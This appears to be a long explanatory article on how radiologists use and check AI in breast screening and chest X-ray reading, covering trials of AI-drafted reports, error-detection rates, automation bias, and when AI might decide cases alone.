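According to OncoDaily's article of the same name, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, while double reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed. Eleven of those 24 were in the 19,917 scans that the AI had cleared alone. Finding each of these 11 cancers would take two radiologists about 3,600 readings in total, or 60 hours at a minute per reading. Because every woman also had the ordinary double reading, the trial could not show how many interval cancers would appear if nobody looked at the low-scoring scans.

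In Germany, the yield from checking the AI's "normal" results was similarly low. When at least one radiologist used the AI, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women examined, and 20 of those recalled had cancer. Besides taking time, the check therefore produced about 94 false alarms for each cancer it caught. In a simulation where nobody read the scans tagged as normal, cancer detection was 16.7% higher and recalls were 15% lower than in the group without AI. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher than in that group.

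The same system also checked the radiologists' work. When a radiologist called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the location. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, and the ones they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer per 11 alerts, compared with one per 7,700 scans when radiologists checked the AI's "normal" results. A second radiologist also read each scan and might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway.

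RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which an AI estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The team set the cutoffs on half of a collection of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half.

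The AI decided 38% of the cases alone. The combined readings found 6.6 cancers and led to 23.6 recalls per 1,000 examinations, almost the same as the 6.7 cancers and 23.9 recalls with double reading. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the uncertainty estimate was essential. When the team relied on the probability of cancer alone, radiologists had to read 91% of the scans to match double reading. These results come from old scans at a single screening unit, and the team did not measure reading time.

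In the Dutch strategy, 19% of recalls would happen without a radiologist seeing the scan. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, suggests that radiologists could review those recalls. This would add little work, since there are only four or five per 1,000 examinations. Checking the scans that the AI confidently classifies as normal would mean reading more than 370 per 1,000, which would undo nearly all of the reduction in workload.

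A cutoff that works on old scans may also fail on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system at 12 British sites and found that the new data differed enough from the old that the cutoff needed resetting. Programs that let AI clear scans would have to keep checking some of those scans to notice such a change, and the time savings above don't include that work.

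### Is it worth the money?

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so AI adds a cost without replacing a second reader. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* modeled adding AI to mammograms given every two years to American women aged 40 to 74. It estimates that AI would prevent 0.13 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women, at a cost of $303,279 for each additional year of life in good health, which is above the usual American limit for good value. The model also predicts 21% more detections of noninvasive cancer, which would add costs without improving health.

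AI should be more worthwhile in Europe, where it can reduce the number of readings, but Norway's figures suggest that the savings are modest. Software licenses, computer systems and local testing cost money, and some of the work involved falls to radiologists, whose time is scarce. Hovda and colleagues think that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers rather than saving time.

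## Correcting reports that an AI has drafted

In the MASAI trial, radiologists were instructed to read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks. When an AI drafts a full report from the images, the radiologist has its conclusions from the start. The radiologist compares the text with the images, corrects or deletes what is wrong, adds what is missing, and signs.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested AI-drafted reports on chest X-rays from 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each X-ray separately, one without AI and the other starting from an AI draft. The model can produce a draft in a second or two on a laptop. A senior radiologist then revised and finalized the reports, so two people had a chance to catch any error in a draft.

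Some tools draft only the impression, using findings that a radiologist has written. The radiologist has already searched the images, so checking the draft mostly means comparing it with the findings. This may be quick, but it provides little evidence about how well people check an AI that has read the scan itself.

### Looking and writing

A mostly correct draft can save a radiologist a lot of writing, but it won't much reduce the time spent examining the images unless the radiologist searches them less thoroughly. When Al Yassin and colleagues timed brain MRI readings, a trainee's draft roughly halved the time spent on dictation and typing but left the time spent on the images about the same.

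If an AI draft removed all 4.2 minutes of dictation and typing, and the radiologist did everything else as before, a scan that took 11 minutes to report would take 6.8. The radiologist would be 1.6 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from spending less time looking at the images or on other activities, such as finding the patient's clinical information.

Studies that time only the editing can make checking seem to take almost no time. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, had two doctors outline the tumors on 30 MRI scans, first by correcting the AI's outlines and then, at least three weeks later, by hand. The study timed the doctors only while they were working on an outline, not while they browsed the images, which is how they would have noticed a tumor that the AI had missed. Recorded time was 91%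 lower with AI for one doctor and 76% lower for the other. The first doctor's median saving was 100%, so in at least half of the cases this doctor spent no recorded time on the AI's outlines.

Hong and colleagues also had two neuroradiologists write reports on the same scans, this time measuring from the first look at the images to the finished report. The AI supplied the position and size of each lesion but no text. It cut total time by 35% for one reader and 20% for the other, though only the first reader's saving was statistically significant. These savings were much smaller than those measured without the time spent looking at the images, but the tasks also differed, so the timing method explains only part of the gap.

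### How long it takes to check a chest X-ray draft

Most of the timing evidence concerns chest X-rays. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays in late 2021. For two months the radiologists could see an AI's results, and for another two months the software hid them. The radiologists never received drafted reports, so the study shows how AI affects examining images more than how it affects writing reports.

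Two other studies did use drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes the first, whose corresponding author worked for the AI's developer. The second, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, appeared in August 2026 and measured radiologists in ordinary practice. The last column of the table below gives the time with AI as a share of the time without it, which is V/D if the radiologist is checking a draft.

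| Study | What the AI supplied | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 radiologists, 18,680 X-rays | Results only | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds | 90% |
| Study with a developer's employee | Draft | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 58% |
| Ordinary practice, 2026 (medians) | Draft | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | 27% |
| Bai and colleagues, junior radiologists | Draft | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | 82% |

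The times without AI range from 15 seconds to nearly two and a half minutes for the same type of image. The researchers can't all have been timing the same activity, so comparing the seconds saved across studies makes little sense. The ratios are a better guide, but they also vary a lot.

The 27% is the most impressive ratio but probably the least precise. The unaided median was 2 minutes, and the middle half of the times ran from 1 to 4 minutes. Those times look rounded to whole minutes, whereas the AI-assisted times are in seconds. If the true unaided median was a minute and a half, the ratio would be 36%, which would still be a large saving.

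Bai and colleagues' ratio is close to the roughly 80% found in the studies of drafts by trainees and radiographers. It was about the same, at 84%, for X-rays with three or more findings. Neither figure includes the senior radiologist's time.

Experts in that trial rated the quality of the AI-assisted reports higher on average than that of the unassisted ones (4.36 versus 4.12). The junior radiologists also seem to have improved the AI's drafts. At least three experts preferred the AI's unedited report to the unassisted radiologist's in 30.4% of cases, and the edited report in 54.3%.

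Expertise may matter more for checking a draft than for writing a report. In the 2026 study of ordinary practice, every group of specialists took a median of 2 minutes to write a report without a draft. With drafts, heart and chest specialists took about 25 seconds, body and liver specialists about 31, and those in other subspecialties about 63. The heart and chest specialists may have been quicker to see whether a draft was right, or more willing to sign it. Rounding could also hide differences in the times without drafts.

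### Why the time savings come from normal images

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reviews 21 studies and concludes that AI improves efficiency mostly on normal images. The study of 18,680 X-rays shows this clearly:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI found nothing | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

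These averages imply that the AI found nothing on about two-thirds of the X-rays.

An abnormal result saved no time because it covers only part of the image. The radiologist still has to search the rest, so checking the AI's finding adds a task without removing one. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down each detection and work out whether it is real.

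The time saved on normal images is harder to reconcile with careful checking. Confirming that an image is normal takes a full search, and the AI wrote nothing for these radiologists, so they should have saved almost no time if they had searched as thoroughly as before. They were 18% faster, most likely because they stopped looking sooner.

That may have been sensible if the AI rarely misses anything, because an image it calls normal is then less likely to contain disease and less worth searching at length. But the radiologists saved time on the part of the check that catches omissions, so they may have missed more disease.

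A full draft can also save time without making the radiologist's search less careful, because a normal report needs little or no editing. In ordinary practice, the median time for a normal chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, which is about as long as the 11 radiologists in the earlier study took to read such an X-ray without AI. So 12 seconds may be enough for an ordinary look, and most of the saving may have come from not having to write. However, a quarter of the normal X-rays took 8 seconds or less, and radiologists are less likely to have searched all of those fully.

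### Drafting only the impression

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) describes two studies of AI that writes the impression from a radiologist's findings. The two studies support different conclusions.

In the first study, which used brain MRI reports, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 seconds to 53 and made the readers' diagnoses more accurate. Junior radiologists benefited most. The second study covered several types of scan. Readers editing an AI-written impression spent an average of 18.29 seconds and changed 12.32 words, compared with 12.20 seconds and 5.74 words for the radiologist baseline.

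The second result shows that readers found more to change in the AI's text. It doesn't show that the AI made work slower overall, since the 12.20 seconds is not the time needed to write an impression from scratch. Some of the changes were probably matters of taste, while others may reflect how much judgment an impression requires. For example, "Probably benign, no follow-up needed" is a conclusion from all the findings, and a reader checking it has to weigh them again.

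### What 101 studies add up to

Huang, Zhu and Ni searched for research up to May 2026 on language models that write or draft medical reports, and found 101 studies. They rated the risk of bias as moderate in 15, high in 72, serious in 14 and low in none.

In 66 studies, the AI produced its output alone and researchers evaluated it afterward. Another 20 involved tools that edited or restructured existing text, and only 15 looked at doctors working with the AI while drafting a report. Most of this research is therefore about the error rate of the AI's reports (e), and much less of it is about how long a check takes (V) or how many errors it catches (s).

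Another weakness is how researchers handled failures, the cases where an AI produces no report or an unusable one. Huang, Zhu and Ni had high or serious concerns about this in all 68 studies that were mainly technical tests. Leaving failures out makes the AI look more accurate, and the checker's job look easier, than they would be in a hospital.

Huang, Zhu and Ni had planned to pool the results if at least two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way, but no outcome met that condition. The 61-second reading time and the 12-second editing time both count as workflow measures, for example, but their average would be meaningless. Some studies of safety counted errors per rating, while others reported how often a majority of raters preferred one report to another. The reviewers asked the original researchers for more data but obtained no unpublished results. They judged the certainty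 of the evidence very low for every main outcome.

The most detailed error figures come from a study of AI-written chest X-ray reports that no radiologist had edited:

| Readers' ratings | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| False-positive finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| False-negative finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |

Each column represents 8,580 ratings. Several ratings can concern the same X-ray, so this is weaker evidence than 8,580 separate X-rays would provide.

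The AI was only slightly worse than the radiologists and made a similar mix of errors. Readers recorded 971 false positives and 1,584 false negatives for the AI. If each counts as one error, 62% of the errors were omissions. A radiologist who checked only the findings stated in the draft could therefore have caught at most 38% of the errors, compared with 20% in the Nottingham study of trainees' overnight reports.

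Doctors' opinions of a report are a poor substitute for counting its errors. In another chest X-ray study, at least half of the raters considered the AI's report as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Both the AI's reports and the clinicians' contained clinically significant errors. A rater can easily prefer a clear, fluent report that leaves out a small tumor, particularly if the rater doesn't see the tumor either.

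### Aidoc's comparison of signed reports

Patients are affected by the errors that remain after the radiologist has corrected the draft. Aidoc, a company whose software supports nearly 2,000 hospitals, is developing a drafting tool called First Read. In June 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted First Read a "breakthrough device" designation for chest X-rays (Aidoc, 2026). This designation can speed up the agency's review but is not an approval.

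In November, Aidoc released results from more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, which Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports. Specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read, and scored them on a scale adapted from RADPEER:

| | With First Read | Without First Read |
| --- | --- | --- |
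| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If First Read caused these differences, it prevented one important discrepancy per 50 CT scans and one per 67 chest X-rays. That would be a substantial benefit, and it would be evidence against the concern that radiologists simply adopt the AI's mistakes.

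Whether First Read caused the difference depends on how cases ended up in each group. Random assignment would make this strong evidence. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, or only some departments had it, the groups could differ in the difficulty of the scans or the skill of the radiologists. Blinding the reviewers doesn't correct for those differences. In Nottingham, serious discrepancies were about 1.8 times as common in scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis as in other scans. Aidoc's two CT groups differ by the same factor, so a big enough imbalance in the types of scan could produce the whole gap. Aidoc calls the study preliminary, and it has an interest in the result.

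The true error rates are probably higher in both groups, because reviewers who score a finished report tend to agree with it, as they do in RADPEER.

Even a fair comparison of signed reports would not show how good radiologists are at checking drafts. If a fraction e of drafts contain an important error, and radiologists catch a fraction s of those and add no errors of their own, the error rate after checking is e(1 − s). A rate of 2.4% could mean that 10% of drafts contained an important error and radiologists caught 76% of them, or that 4% did and radiologists caught 40%. Patients do equally well in both cases, but in the second the low error rate is due more to the AI's drafting than to the radiologists' checking.

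### Discharge documents for children

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department that counted errors in both the drafts and the final documents. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI running on the hospital's own computers. Doctors edited the drafts before signing. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

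| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected | Detection rate (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| Both | 44 | 24 | 55% |

The numbers are small, so if we treat the errors as independent, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 95% for additions and from about 11% to 50% for abbreviations. But those ranges don't overlap, so the doctors were almost certainly worse at catching the abbreviations.

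The difference between local claims and claims of absence can't explain this, because both types of error are errors of commission, which the doctor can see in the text and compare with the patient's record. Yesil suggests that unsupported additions stand out, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks plausible and doctors skim past it. For example, "RA" can mean room air or rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a sentence about a test that never took place. But an expansion appears where the doctor expects words to be, and may contain most of the right ones. So a local claim is easy to check only if something prompts the reader to check it.

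Twenty of these errors reached the final documents, or about one for every three AI drafts. The trial's assessors considered none of the discrepancies in the final documents serious, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

Omissions may be common in such drafts too. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested GPT-4, a much older model, on 100 emergency visits. It invented content in 42% of its summaries and left out relevant information in 47%. Most of these errors could have done little harm. The invented content was most common in the plan for the patient's care, while the omissions were mostly in the patient's history and physical examination. A doctor who knew this could check the plan for invented content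 and the history and examination for omissions.

### Why counting edits does not measure missed errors

Doctors in the children's trial changed 48 of the 58 drafts (83%) but left in 16 wrong abbreviations. A hospital that tracked only edits would miss those errors and might conclude from the high edit rate that its doctors were reviewing the drafts carefully.

Many edits also have nothing to do with errors, and some may make a document worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarizes a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes with and without AI drafts. On a scale of 1 to 5, raters gave the edited drafts 4.23 for completeness, higher than the 4.03 for notes written without AI but slightly lower than the 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The doctors had presumably cut some details that the raters considered useful.

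The share of drafts that doctors correct doesn't show how many errors they miss, even when only edits that fix real errors are counted. That share is the AI's error rate multiplied by the fraction of its errors that the doctors catch. Suppose one hospital's AI makes an error in 10% of drafts and its doctors catch 30% of the errors, while another's AI errs in 3% and its doctors catch them all. Both hospitals correct 3% of drafts, but errors remain in 7% of the first hospital's reports and in none of the second's. If corrections at one hospital fall by half after a software update, the AI may have improved or the doctors may have started to trust it too much.

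To tell these apart, someone has to find the errors in the drafts independently of the doctors who edited them. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's unedited output with the final record. An auditor can trace each statement in a discharge document back to the patient's chart. For a scan, the auditor has to search the images again, and will miss some of what the AI and the first radiologist missed.

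To estimate a detection rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points, auditors need a sample of about 80 errors. If 5% of drafts contain one, they must examine about 1,600 drafts, which at 10 minutes each takes about 270 hours. If the AI improves until only 0.5% of drafts contain an error, the same estimate takes about 2,700 hours.

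## Letting the AI decide some cases alone

Instead of having a radiologist check every AI draft, a hospital could let the AI decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to radiologists, with or without the AI's prediction, as some of the breast screening studies did. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) worked out the best division for chest X-rays and found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

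### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The experiment used old X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The 227 radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both, or neither. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

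Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. These repeated readings show how the AI changed a radiologist's judgment of the same X-ray.

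Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. They read every X-ray with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with these experts. Many chest conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model whose only input is the image. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, it assigns the higher probability to the one with the finding 85% of the time. By this measure, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. That ranking depends heavily on whose answers count as correct. When the other participants' answers are used instead of the five experts', the AI is more accurate than only 43–48% of the radiologists.

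Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's. But on average their estimates got no closer to the experts' answers, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' answers.

The average was flat because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with a prediction when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also tended to help radiologists who had been unsure on their own and to hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

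Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the experiment using 15 findings and a simpler score, which counts a judgment as correct if it falls on the same side of 50% as the experts'. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, or about one more correct judgment in every 190. Some of that gain may come from the 35 radiologists who had already seen the X-rays once before they got the AI's help. Radiologists tended to gain more if they were less accurate to begin with, or if their confidence better matched their accuracy.

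### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: how much more likely that evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

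log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI)

A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. The estimates are 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, a pattern called automation neglect, which is the opposite of automation bias.

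In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, so it also gives 25%. Its prediction adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 25%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, or 50%.

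If missing a finding is twice as bad as a false alarm, follow-up makes sense only above 33%. Only one in four of these patients has the finding, so the AI has turned a sensible decision into a bad one. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach about 34%, still just above that threshold. Giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from double counting, but it also wastes good predictions.

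The AI can even push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 50%, and the AI gives 25% based on the same shadow. The radiologist should usually lower the estimate. But 25% is higher than the 10% of patients who have the finding, so a radiologist who ignores that both estimates come from the same shadow will treat the AI's as further evidence of disease. The radiologists seem to have done this. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

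Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what ignoring the overlap should do to the radiologist's belief, and compared this with what the AI did to the radiologist's error (the gap between the stated probability and the experts' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1):

| Predicted effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
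| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. Automation neglect alone could not cause the losses, because a radiologist who gives too little weight to truly new evidence still moves toward the right answer, and so should never do worse than without it.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights. When the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' probabilities to match how often the experts found disease, the version with double counting still fit best, but the weights became 0.60 and 0.64. Much of the apparent neglect of the AI may therefore come from how radiologists use a probability scale.

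The log-odds formula may also be wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They changed their minds most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, whereas the formula predicts the biggest changes when people are unsure. Two other models predicted their answers better than the formula did. The participants weren't experts, though, and the AI gave them a verdict rather than a probability.

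### When does the AI add something?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how valuable an independent second opinion can be. In its example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If there is only one opinion and it is positive, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats the doctor's judgment, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who believes it is 83.1% greatly overestimates it.

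Amin and colleagues define the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, the person gives the AI's evidence full weight but ignores the overlap. What happens as the AI improves depends on how large the overlap is:

- With little overlap, even a weak AI helps.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and a stronger one helps.
- With a lot of overlap, the person should never use the AI as an assistant. The best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

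In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best, unless people get better at using it. An AI that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist probably overlaps a lot with the radiologist. It would overlap less if it used information the radiologist lacks.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) look at errors instead of evidence. They prove that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with a person's, the person can find a way of using the AI that is guaranteed to help, even without knowing exactly how good each of them is. Negative correlation is a demanding condition. The pairs of human readers discussed earlier had positively correlated misses, and CheXpert's predictions were also positively correlated with the radiologists'.

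### Who should read which X-ray?

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI reads every X-ray first, at no cost. A human reading costs $10 with or without AI, about what the researchers paid. For each level of probability that the AI might give, the best option is the one with the lowest value of

m × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

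Here m is the cost of a missed finding in dollars. False alarms cost about half as much, judging by the radiologists' own decisions about follow-up. Nobody knows the right value of m, so the researchers tried a wide range. The results for airspace opacity are:

| Cost of a missed finding | Radiologists as they behaved | Radiologists who combine evidence correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $100 | AI alone decides nearly every case | AI alone decides nearly every case |
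| Very high | AI alone decides 49%; radiologists decide 51%, mostly without AI | At $10,000, AI alone decides 21% and radiologists with AI decide 79% |

If a missed finding costs $100, a $10 reading pays for itself only when it prevents the equivalent of one missed finding in every 10 X-rays, and few readings do.

The more harm a missed finding would do, the more cases go to radiologists, but rarely to radiologists who see the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. When the AI is uncertain, a radiologist does better without seeing the prediction. A radiologist who sees the prediction also costs as much as one who doesn't.

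A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would do at least as well with the AI's prediction as without it, at the same cost, so there would be no reason to hide the prediction. The AI would still decide some cases alone, because in those cases the radiologist would only confirm its decision.

The most accurate allocation produces fewer errors than having unassisted radiologists read every case, and it saves $4.90 per case. These figures come from the radiologists' observed performance, so they don't depend on the model of belief updating.

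But the calculation considers one finding at a time, and the hospital pays for a full reading if any finding on a patient's X-ray needs a radiologist. If there were five findings, and each independently needed a radiologist in 51% of patients, 97% of patients would need one. In practice, the same patients would often need a radiologist for several findings, so the true share would be lower, but the savings would still shrink a lot.

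The cases were also old, so no patient's care was at stake. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the cases the AI couldn't settle might read them differently. CheXpert is old too. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that American regulators have cleared a chest X-ray tool that uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. A more accurate AI should decide more cases alone, but the experiment can't show how many. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusion holds for generative AI, including tools that draft whole reports.

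Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA (2025).

### Normal chest X-rays that no doctor reads

An AI that clears normal X-rays judges whether anything is wrong, so it avoids the problem of checking for only one finding. It could save a lot of work in some settings. In Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, 88% of 522 chest X-rays from general practices and outpatient clinics in one English hospital trust were normal.

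Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, review 11 studies of such systems. In nearly all of them, the AI did not actually replace the doctor. Researchers compared its answers with a reference standard. The counts for six of the studies give these results:

| Setting | X-rays the AI would clear | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | X-rays cleared per miss |
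| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1,250 |
| Health screening, South Korea | 42.9% | 2.8% | 140 |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 53.0% | 8.0% | 49 |
| Hospital, Singapore | 28.6% | 2.4% | 20 |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 8.5% | 0.9% | 13 |
| General population, India | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1,000 |

(The review gives 28% for Denmark, but that is the share of normal X-rays cleared, not of all X-rays.)

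The Danish system missed a much smaller share of abnormal X-rays than the one in the Emirates. Yet an X-ray the Danish system cleared was almost 100 times as likely to be abnormal as one cleared in the Emirates, because 72% of the Danish X-rays were abnormal, compared with only 1.5% of those in the Emirates. A system's sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to skip the human reading.

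Without AI, the radiologists timed in the previous section took about 13 seconds to read an X-ray on which the AI had found nothing. At that speed, a radiologist who checked the X-rays the AI had cleared and caught every miss would need four and a half hours per miss in the Emirates, about four minutes in Singapore and less than three in Denmark. Skipping the check could make sense for visa screening, but it looks like a poor way to save time in the two hospital settings. Some of the misses would be harmless, such as old scars, so the time per important miss would be longer in all three places.

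Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. They rely partly on a large Russian study by their own lead author, in which the AI cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays, missed only 290 abnormal ones and raised no false alarms. This result is hard to believe because it implies that 45% of a general screening population had abnormal X-rays, while their review gives the usual range as 1–20%. The Indian result also needs caution, because that system cleared almost every X-ray but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

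### What the law allowed in 2026

Whether a hospital may use such a system depends on the country. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, April 2026) said that British law prohibited it, because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report. In Europe, Oxipit has a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device there, for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. Vara received one for normal mammograms in September 2026, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). In the United States, approved AI tools typically support a doctor's decision rather than replace it, and Aidoc's drafting tool writes only "preliminary" report text, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology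 News, 2026).

Other obstacles would remain even if the British radiation rules changed. Data protection law lets people opt out of important decisions that a machine makes alone, so hospitals would need a way to send those patients' X-rays to a radiologist. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer or the hospital would be responsible for a missed cancer. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported AI that works autonomously.

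An AI can also give the wrong advice by correctly reporting an image as normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An AI given only the image can't take the smoking history and symptoms into account. In the Agarwal experiment, too, clinical history was the information that made radiologists more accurate.

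As in breast screening, radiologists would have to keep checking some of the cleared scans, and Nash and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. But if one cleared X-ray in 1,250 is abnormal, a sample of 1,000 has about a 45% chance of containing no misses. If the AI's miss rate doubled, that chance would still be about 20%, so a hospital would need a much larger sample to detect the change reliably.

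## Whether reviewers notice when the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

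| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If choosing the right category counts as catching the error, the least experienced radiologists caught about 20% of the AI's errors and the most experienced caught 45% (the detection rate, s). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, a mistake that leads to unnecessary tests.

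The table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table compares ratings made with wrong and correct suggestions but includes none made without a suggestion. Radiologists working alone would not have rated all 12 correctly either. Some rating errors also make no difference to the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a similar experiment with residents, treats categories 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean benign.

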